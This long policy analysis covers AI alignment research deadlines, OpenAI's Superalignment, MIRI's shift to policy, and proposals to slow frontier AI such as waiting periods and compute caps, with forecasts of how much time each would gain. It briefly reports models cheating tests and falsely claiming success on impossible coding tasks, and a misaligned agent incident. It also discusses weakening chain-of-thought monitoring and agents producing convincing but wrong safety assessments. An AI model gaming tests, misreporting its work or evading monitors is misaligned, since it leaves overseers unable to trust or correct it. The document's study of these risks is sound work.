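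So the incident was partly a failure to use tools that already worked. It still reflects poorly on alignment training, which should make a model behave acceptably in unfamiliar situations, including when nobody has added the usual instructions. Amodei argues that the damage was small because the agents were not yet very capable, and that a more capable but equally misaligned group could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

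The OpenAI incident shows how slowly people may recognise a warning, although a single incident involving an unreleased research model can't show whether alignment is getting better or worse over time. An OpenAI team noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. The company uncovered the full activity only after an alert on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first signs, and published its full report on 26 August. A government would have known even less, since OpenAI had all the records.

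### Results that nobody can check

Unlike the incident, which left evidence that people could examine, automated alignment research may fail without leaving any. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. All four authors, including Irving, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

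Experts can verify the answers to some research tasks, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. Other tasks require judgement, and human judgement is systematically flawed on some of them. Alignment research can't avoid this last kind of task, because nobody can safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to cause a disaster. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows about the system they are worried about.

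Combining the evidence is also harder than it looks, because carefully done studies can all be wrong if they share a false assumption. Suppose that ten studies each have a 50% chance of wrongly clearing a misaligned model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If there is instead a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and therefore clear the model, and their errors are otherwise independent, the chance of a unanimous mistake is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10. That is about 10%, roughly a hundred times higher.

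Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in the work of AI agents. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, and reviewers will have far more research to read. Current models already behave badly when a task is too hard. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

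Developers might discover a mistake in alignment research only after they had released a dangerous system, whereas in most sciences later work eventually exposes mistakes. A mistake could also spread from one generation of AI agents to the next, because each generation would help judge whether its successor was safe.

Progress on measurable problems may carry over to other problems, and there is some evidence for this. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on unseen benchmarks and larger models, and the advice data from Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour in situations that looked quite different from those in the data. An agent that learns to predict the results of honesty tests might also learn something about what makes a model honest, and could then help design better tests. Even if it didn't, agents that handled the measurable failures would leave people more time for the others.

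This is a good reason to continue the research, but it can't settle the question. In each case, researchers knew the improvement had carried over because another test confirmed it. No such test exists for the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. For those tasks, researchers would need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a way to break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. Breaking up hard judgements still leaves people with some difficult ones, and no existing method deals well with studies that share the same mistake.

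### How clear the result would be

Some failures of alignment research are easier to recognize than others. If researchers look for a way to align the next model and don't find one, they know they have failed, and a government could treat that day as the result date. If they wrongly believe they have found a solution, there may be no result date until something goes badly wrong.

Clear results are most likely for narrow goals. Anthropic could report in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one safety goal almost three months early, because it had said in advance whose performance its system for finding jailbreaks had to match. Chain-of-thought monitoring also produced a fairly clear warning, since OpenAI could measure the decline from one model to the next. But this did not settle the argument, because OpenAI had announced that monitoring was now compulsory for more of its own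 training and testing eleven days before Pachocki described it as less and less reliable. That is sensible for a company with nothing better, but it shows that developers can depend more on a safety method even as it declines.

Alignment research as a whole is unlikely to produce a clear negative result. More probably, there will be a series of partial failures, each with a plausible explanation, while the average behaviour of new models improves. Researchers could disagree in good faith, from the same evidence, about whether the problem was the method, the training data or a missing safeguard, as they can about the Hugging Face incident.

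Such a dispute would use up time. In the earlier example, a result in month 24 left less than 12 months to make a new policy binding before the closing date. If people argued about the result for six months, less than six months would remain.

Better tests could help settle whether to rely on automated research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents old research problems that people have solved but whose answers the agents don't know. If reviewers missed most of the planted errors, that would be strong evidence against relying on automated research, and it would come before anyone had to depend on that research. Finding the errors would show only that reviewers could catch the kinds of mistakes someone had thought to plant.

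Tests like these can therefore show failure more convincingly than success. A government that set the pass mark and the month in advance, and counted anything less as failure, wouldn't have to wait for researchers to agree.

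## Developers' research deadlines and what became of them

Developers have sometimes set deadlines for their own research. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself until 2027 to solve a central problem of alignment, and it later set dates for automating its research. So far it would have been a poor plan for a government to wait for one of these dates and act if the company reported failure, because companies can drop or redefine a research programme without announcing that it failed.

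### OpenAI's four-year plan

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. They wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Existing methods depended on people judging what an AI system does, and people would not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. To make sure that they could trust this researcher, they would:

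1. Train it with the help of other AI systems, which would evaluate work that people find hard to judge, and study how the training carried over to tasks nobody could supervise.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and check that their methods caught them.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to be spent over the four years. Because that amount was fixed, the entire pledge would have equalled only 5% of the company's compute after two years if the total had doubled every year.

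The standard for success was unusually demanding, because the team would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem. If it could not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately", but it didn't describe such a plan. That same month, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira replied in The Information with *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, in which he called for the company to stop first.

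OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, with more than three years left, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, and the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. One source said that nobody had defined the pledge, so it could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, which was still consistent with the last of these readings.

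Superalignment ended without producing a result a government could use. Its researchers never had the means to try the plan properly, so they hadn't shown that the problem was too hard to solve in four years. OpenAI didn't call the project a failure. The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, said they would put more emphasis on testing models under development, which Kahn contrasts with theoretical work on making future models safe. The main policy change was inside the company. Later that month, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to advise on critical safety decisions, as Fortune (2024) reported.

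Work on the team's aims mostly moved elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. More safety researchers had left OpenAI by August, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, according to Fortune (2024). Kirchner is one of the three researchers behind the 2026 Anthropic experiment in which AI agents fixed measurable alignment failures. That experiment is close to what Superalignment set out to do, so work on the idea has continued and made real progress, but without the 2027 deadline.

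### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI announced two new dates in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki planned for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, and for a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. Altman said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, and that the company might fail completely to meet these goals.

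OpenAI met the intern target on time. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had a system that could do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This fits the 27-hour time horizon that METR measured for public models, which is a little over three working days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

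The definition has no minimum success rate, though, which makes the target easier to meet, and OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with much shorter tasks. A company deciding whether to leave alignment research to such a system would need a stricter test.

The March 2028 target has become vaguer since OpenAI announced it. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, OpenAI expected only that AI systems might do "a significant fraction of our research" by then, alongside its staff. In September it again reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher, but one that works under human supervision. If AI does 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028 and people supervise all of it, OpenAI could honestly report success by the June wording, even though the same result could fairly count as a failure under the 2025 announcement.

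The purpose of OpenAI's target has also changed since 2023. Superalignment's goal was to solve alignment, whereas OpenAI can meet the new target by building an automated AI researcher, whether or not it is good at alignment research. OpenAI says such a system could also work on alignment, and that it will need AI's help to make enough progress on the problem. But meeting the target would only give the company a better tool for alignment research, and would not guarantee that the research succeeds.

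### MIRI gives up on research alone

MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation that changed its aims because it judged its research too slow. It had already changed them once. Its founders created it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment.

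In 2017 MIRI started new engineering-heavy research projects. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that they had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as MIRI's main work. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around then and spent the next two years looking for better plans (MIRI, 2024). It turned to policy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024.

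MIRI gave two reasons in that announcement. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also gained some hope in politics, because the public and officials were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

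MIRI's new priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a halt of "a very long time", until the world finds some realistic way forward. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch" that they could later use on a dangerous project or the whole field. A month later, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier development "before it is too late". MIRI called such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

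One MIRI researcher dissented in the announcement. The researcher thought MIRI was best at research, and expected more from persuading company leaders and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the following one to three years. A commenter on the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and succeed only in discouraging people from technical work.

MIRI's decision is weak evidence that alignment research in general had stalled. MIRI had tested only its own research direction, and many researchers rejected its low opinion of everyone else's work. Belrose's explanation, that MIRI had nothing realistic to experiment on, could account for much of its failure.

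The dates are informative whoever was right. MIRI turned to policy more than two years after Soares's verdict, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues there appeared only in 2025, more than four years after the verdict. MIRI was small, sold no products and already believed that the danger was extreme, so it had fewer reasons to hesitate than a large company would. But a campaign for a worldwide halt would probably have found few listeners in 2021, so part of the delay was a wait for politics to change. A government that learned of a failure at the wrong moment might have to wait too.

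### Changes of direction without a change of policy

When a research direction disappoints, its researchers usually try another. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The team had tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, but a simpler technique worked better. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues described the team's wider move to practical problems.

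This was good scientific practice. The team tested a popular method on a useful task, published the disappointing result and moved on. Nobody outside the field changed a policy because of it, and they had no obvious reason to, since the team had other methods to try and nobody had made a slowdown depend on this one. But if the team switched methods ten times in a row, each switch would look equally reasonable, even if none of the new methods was going to be ready in time.

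### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind expect

Anthropic has published expectations about automated research but no target like OpenAI's. In a June 2026 essay, it wrote that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It added that, if current trends hold, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. 龙 writes in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that according to the essay, self-improvement could arrive within two years (by June 2028) or sooner.

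In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about 26% of its research and development tasks under human supervision and high-level direction, up from zero in February. Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building*, notes that the company didn't say how close it thought self-improvement was. Under OpenAI's June wording, 26% might already count as a significant fraction.

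Google DeepMind's conflicting statements from October and November describe progress it has already made, so they don't give officials a date to plan around.

Anthropic did connect its expectations to a possible change of policy. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company wants AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. That would be a success of capability research, whereas Superalignment's footnote was about a failure of alignment research, so a government watching for one could miss the other.

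### How much time the deadlines leave

| Programme or forecast | Began or announced | Deadline or expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's engineering-heavy research | 2017 | None | Judged largely failed in December 2020; policy came first from 2023 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Dissolved in May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders | Before 2025 | None | Lower priority since March 2025 |
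| OpenAI's research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | In progress |
| Self-improvement, as Anthropic sees it | June 2026 | Possibly by June 2028 | Not yet reached |

The next table applies the timing condition, assuming that each developer reported failure on its own date and that a government needed 18 months to turn its decision into a binding rule, as in the earlier example. Nobody knows the closing date, so the table uses dates one, three and five years from now. The one-year case is close to Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation, in which full self-improvement is less than a year away.

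| Date of the reported failure | Rule takes effect | Months left if the closing date is December 2027 | Months left if it is December 2029 | Months left if it is December 2031 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2026 (intern) | March 2028 | 15 | 39 | 63 |
| July 2027 (Superalignment) | January 2029 | 5 | 29 | 53 |
| March 2028 (automated researcher) | September 2029 | 0 | 21 | 45 |
| June 2028 (self-improvement) | December 2029 | 0 | 18 | 42 |

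If the closing date is December 2027, all of these deadlines are too late, including the one that has passed, because a government would have had to decide by June 2026. A government that had prepared well enough to cut its lead time to ten months could decide as late as early February 2027, but that is still before any of the remaining deadlines. If the closing date is December 2029, a failure reported in March 2028 would leave three months to spare, and one reported in June 2028 would leave none. A government that waits would have a comfortable margin only in the five-year case.

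An early sign of trouble can be more useful than a report delivered on time. If a government had treated the end of Superalignment in May 2024 as a failure, it could have had a rule in force by November 2025, 38 months sooner than if it had waited until July 2027 to act. It would have been acting on a management decision rather than a scientific result, but the scientific result was never going to arrive. If the pledge had been precise, an auditor could have found even earlier that the team wasn't getting its promised share of compute, within months of the pledge, because OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter.

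The March 2028 row is too simple, because a government could have less time if OpenAI meets that target than if it misses it. Missing it would be partly good news. If OpenAI can't build an automated researcher by then, capabilities have probably advanced more slowly than it hoped, and the closing date may be later too. It would be more dangerous if the researcher arrived on time but was much better at capability research than at alignment. If OpenAI needed another year to find this out, the result date would be March 2029, and a rule that takes 18 months would bind in September 2030, nine months too late for a closing date of December 2029.

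### The same researcher on both sides

OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that automated researchers will help solve alignment, but a system that can do alignment research can usually do capability research too. OpenAI says that it can't assume alignment will keep pace, and that its reasons for building such a system don't mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

Speeding up everything equally makes the timing worse. In the earlier example, the rule was six months late. If automated researchers made both kinds of research twice as fast from the start, the result would come in month 12 instead of month 24, and the closing date might move up from month 36 to month 18. The government would still need its 18 months, so its rule would arrive in month 30, a full year late. If both kinds of research run k times as fast, the rule is late by

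**18 − 12/k months**

because the 12 months between the result and the closing date shrink while the government's lead time stays the same. At three times the speed, the rule is 14 months late. This exaggerates the effect somewhat, since chips don't spread faster and elections don't come sooner just because research has sped up.

The outcome is very different if the speed-up is uneven. If only alignment research became twice as fast, the result would come in month 12 and the rule in month 30, six months before the original closing date. If only capability research doubled in speed, the closing date would pass in month 18, before anyone knew the result. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a company divides the automated researchers' time between the two.

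OpenAI's record with Superalignment isn't encouraging. It promised the team a fifth of its compute and delivered far less, even though its chief scientist was leading the team. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says that OpenAI now directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He says alignment is also part of the reason. OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics, he writes, but it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent.

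A company also can't cleanly separate alignment research from general AI research. Pachocki points out that past progress in the two was closely tied. Training on human feedback made the early assistants work, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when models learned to reason in text. This is a fair argument against having stopped before reasoning models existed, because researchers would have lacked one of their best tools. It is a weaker argument for going faster now, because improvements in the models are also making chain-of-thought monitoring less effective.

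Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. Kahn calls this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. It isn't entirely circular, because a defender with the best model could repair the world's software before attackers had anything as good, and would gain from being early even if attackers caught up later. But the argument assumes that the defender's own model is aligned, which the research was supposed to establish. Pachocki doesn't use the argument to defend full speed. *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common and that he signed the July letter on pacing.

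A company could stop improving its automated researcher once it is good enough to help with alignment, and keep it on that work until the results are in. Companies can stop quickly. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training the day after the alert about the Hugging Face incident. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Keeping an automated researcher on alignment for a year would be much harder, because every month the company would have to turn down the capability gains the same system could deliver.

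## Forecasts of how much time the proposed slowdowns would gain

A company could turn down capability gains more easily if its rivals had to do the same. Several proposals from late 2026 would require this, and forecasters have estimated how much time some of them would gain. Estimates for the steps that Amodei described in November range from two days to five months. A tight cap on research compute might gain about a year.

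### Four ways to slow down

Under a waiting period, a company cannot use a new model to develop better ones until a set time has passed. It can still sell and test the model, but its researchers have to keep working with an older one.

A research compute cap limits how much of a company's compute can go into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Their rule would reduce the share for capability research to about a fifth and raise the share for serving customers to about half.

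A company can also delay a training run, usually the pretraining of its next model, while its other research continues.

A safety-case rule limits the speed of development only indirectly. The company has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. If outside auditors find it unconvincing, development halts until the company has answered their concerns. The think tank IFP proposes a related approach. Once risky forms of automated AI research crossed a threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources from that research into safety or into spreading the AI they already have.

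Almost all of these rules depend on knowing what a company does with its chips. A company could observe a waiting period on the chips that inspectors know about and ignore it on others, which is why Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants audited reports of compute use before anything else. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that thorough audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15% cap could use 21% without being caught, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

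### Amodei's November proposals

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

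As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted to improve alignment and security, which did not yet meet the standard it had set, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

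Some readers doubted that the pause was a real sacrifice. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The announcement alone can't settle this, but audited compute reports from before and during the delay would help.

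### How the AI Futures Project estimates the delay

The AI Futures Project simulates how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In its model, progress depends on compute for training and experiments, on human researchers and on AI agents. Better agents find software improvements faster, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. To estimate a policy's effect, the forecasters run the model with and without the policy and compare when AI reaches certain milestones.

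A waiting period slows the simulated research by limiting it to older agents, and the same wait leaves researchers further behind if AI improves faster. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months. If the newest model can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, a model 14 days older can do tasks of about 25 hours, one 90 days older about 15 hours, and one nine months older about five hours.

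The loss also accumulates, because researchers with weaker agents take longer to produce the next model. By the time they are allowed to use it, they are even further behind where they would have been without the wait. A wait can therefore delay a distant milestone by more than the length of the wait.

Lifland reports the project's results for Amodei's proposals. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, measuring the delay to superintelligence. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's rough estimate of how long a compute cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration that could follow once AI does its own research.

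| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
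| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The two sets of estimates for waiting periods agree fairly well, but both come from the same model, so the agreement mostly confirms that the two groups used it similarly.

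Lifland describes the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait as highly uncertain medians from wide distributions. The figures also rest on two generous assumptions. One is that the rule starts in January 2027, which would be very fast for a law even if Congress wanted one. A later start would slow less of the research leading up to each milestone.

The second is that every small improvement to a model triggers a new wait. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid the wait by improving a model in steps too small to count. Six updates of 5% each compound to a 34% gain. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its full waiting period, rather than with the previous update.

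The six-week delay shrinks to two or three days in the model because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods while the run waits, and presumably start it with better ones. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, because a company that launches a product six weeks late can lose customers even if its research has barely slowed.

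### Why a compute cap gains more

A rough calculation gives a result close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of one year. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% leaves the company with less than a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have for research. If its total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, its research compute will reach any given level about a year later. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out researchers and AI agents. The company also keeps everything it has already learned, so the delay would build up gradually.

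Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another reason to expect a large effect. Tadepalli puts AI's own share of Anthropic's recent acceleration below 50%, rather than METR's 80%, because a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that compute accounts for part of the gain. One version of the argument uses this formula:

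**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Labour includes people and AI agents. If labour stayed the same, a cut from 64% to 15% would immediately reduce software progress to about 52% of its former rate. A waiting period affects only the labour term in this formula, so if older agents made labour 10% less productive, progress would slow by about 6%.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model to derive that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. They would then take two years to grow tenfold, instead of one year at METR's current rate. The result assumes that AI can't keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, which is what most worries supporters of pacing.

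Waiting periods are more useful when progress is faster, because old agents are then a bigger handicap. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, with the cap slowing research immediately and the waiting period having more effect later.

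A cap's effect on safety depends on both the delay and how the freed compute is used. Larsen and Dean would give much of it to customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead models taking extra safety compute from customers, mostly early in the takeoff period. At the baseline limit on lost services, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. So in this model, a company could get nearly all of the available safety benefit without slowing down as long as safety research is productive, but the extra compute achieves little if that research has stalled.

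### Caps or safety cases

Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. elifland and romeo note that Evan Hubinger also prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute away from research, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. The AI Futures Project now argues against relying on such a system.

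Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives the group's main reasons:

1. The rule stops a company only when a model is nearly too dangerous to deploy. By then, thieves may already be able to steal the methods for building it, and there may be too little time to negotiate with other countries.
2. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of causing serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve.
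3. The likely result is that companies continue as before with a stamp of approval.

Westover adds that the rule could discourage companies from testing models on tasks where the models might behave badly. He also finds a promise to stop later hard to believe, and thinks a company shows its rivals that it is serious by giving something up now.

Work by Bowkis and colleagues supports the second reason. They expect AI agents to produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. If companies used such agents to write their safety cases, auditors might approve a dangerous model in good faith. The first reason is weaker against Amodei's whole proposal, which doesn't rely on safety cases alone. His waiting period would apply to every model that advanced the frontier far enough, however safe it seemed.

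The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that a good safety-case system would be better than a constant compute cap. A cap gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, but the time would be worth more later, when moving too fast is riskier and AI can help with alignment. A safety case also gives a company a reason to withdraw a misaligned model or choose a safer design, which a cap does not. In August, the project had already described a maximum risk level, enforced by outside assessors, as its best guess at the ideal system.

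The project and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about what auditors can do now. A cap requires much less of them, since they can measure compute but not the risk of a disaster that has never happened. They would still have to decide what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Alignment and capability research have often overlapped, so this definition could put useful alignment work under the cap.

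The August proposal suggests avoiding this problem by requiring companies to devote a minimum share of compute, such as 25%, to safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would have to publish discoveries that its competitors could use, so auditors would have less need to judge what each project was for. However, a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant to the models it builds.

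### Whether small steps are worth taking

Häggström says the 14-day offer almost leaves him speechless. He calculates that it would gain 84 days in total, assuming that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to braking from 90 km/h to 50 in fog, and he now thinks 85 would have been fairer.

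His calculation is too generous to Amodei, because research continues with the previous model during each wait. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half his figure. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. More broadly, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that careful operations and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable systems.

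The best argument for small steps is that they prepare for larger ones. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and values it as practice. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise. In August, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should start immediately, but all wanted a moderate trial to build the experience needed to do more later. Larsen and Dean expect regulators to write workable rules faster if companies have already tested the reporting system.

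The 14-day trial could help more by shortening the policy lead time than through its direct delay. Under the timing condition, cutting the policy lead time by a month helps as much as moving the closing date back by a month. If the trial let a government write and enforce a longer waiting period even four weeks sooner, that would help about as much as the trial's direct effect on the later milestone.

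For the trial to be useful to regulators, they would need to know which updates triggered a wait, whether staff got around it and how much research slowed. In his September essay, Amodei gave embedded evaluators the task of checking that companies keep their commitments, so they could record these details at Anthropic. Without those records, the trial will not show that anyone can enforce a waiting period, only that a company can announce one.

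### The time gained and the time needed

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, the wait of 60 to 90 days would gain about 3.5 to 5 months, even at the later of the two milestones. The 14-day version would gain about one month. Unless the forecasts are far too low, neither would gain the year or two that Amodei considers valuable.

Extrapolating from Gould and Bostock's two results suggests that a longer wait, of roughly six to seven months, might gain a year's delay. This is only a rough guide because it goes well beyond the range they reported. Westover suggests a six-month wait, and the August proposal suggests nine months. The wait under Amodei's own law could reach that range if the agency used its power to extend it, so the initial 60 to 90 days matters less than how readily the agency would extend it.

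The AI Futures Project thinks many years are necessary, but Lifland means necessary to make the risk very small, whereas Amodei was describing how to reduce it greatly. The project also believes a year of slowdown, used wisely, would reduce the risk substantially. It doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Larsen and Dean accordingly call the year their cap would gain "most likely insufficient" and would use it to set up something more durable, such as the international deal in the project's Plan A.

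In the earlier example, the closing date was month 36 and the government's rule arrived in month 42. A five-month gain would move the closing date to month 41, one month before the rule arrives. A one-year gain would move it to month 48, leaving six months to spare if slower capability progress doesn't also delay the research result. The 14-day wait makes almost no difference to this government, but it could be decisive for one that would otherwise miss the date by three weeks.

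The AI Futures Project expects China to catch up with a halted United States in about a year, so it thinks a slowdown by the United States alone can gain at most about a year. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic, because the American advantage lies mainly in having about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies used 15% of their compute for capability research and Chinese companies used 64% of theirs, the American companies would still use about twice as much in total. But that compute would be divided among several competing companies, and the advantage would shrink if export controls failed.

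## How long governments take to act: precedents and the record since 2023

A slowdown that gains five months or a year helps most if governments can finish a binding rule in that time. In the earlier example, they took 18 months to get from a decision to a binding rule. Real cases range from about three months, for an order a president can issue alone, to more than eight years, for a treaty. No government has decided to pause or slow AI development, so for AI this period hasn't begun.

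### The biologists' moratorium

Supporters of a pause often cite the biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974. The 2023 open letter quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers adopted in 2017 at the Californian conference centre where those biologists had met.

Recombinant DNA experiments combine genetic material from different organisms. In June 1973, scientists who had just heard about the technique at a conference voted to warn the US National Academy of Sciences of possible hazards. In July 1974, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. Scientists at the Asilomar meeting in February 1975 agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound the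 researchers it funded. The voluntary stop came 13 months after the first warning, and binding rules came after three years.

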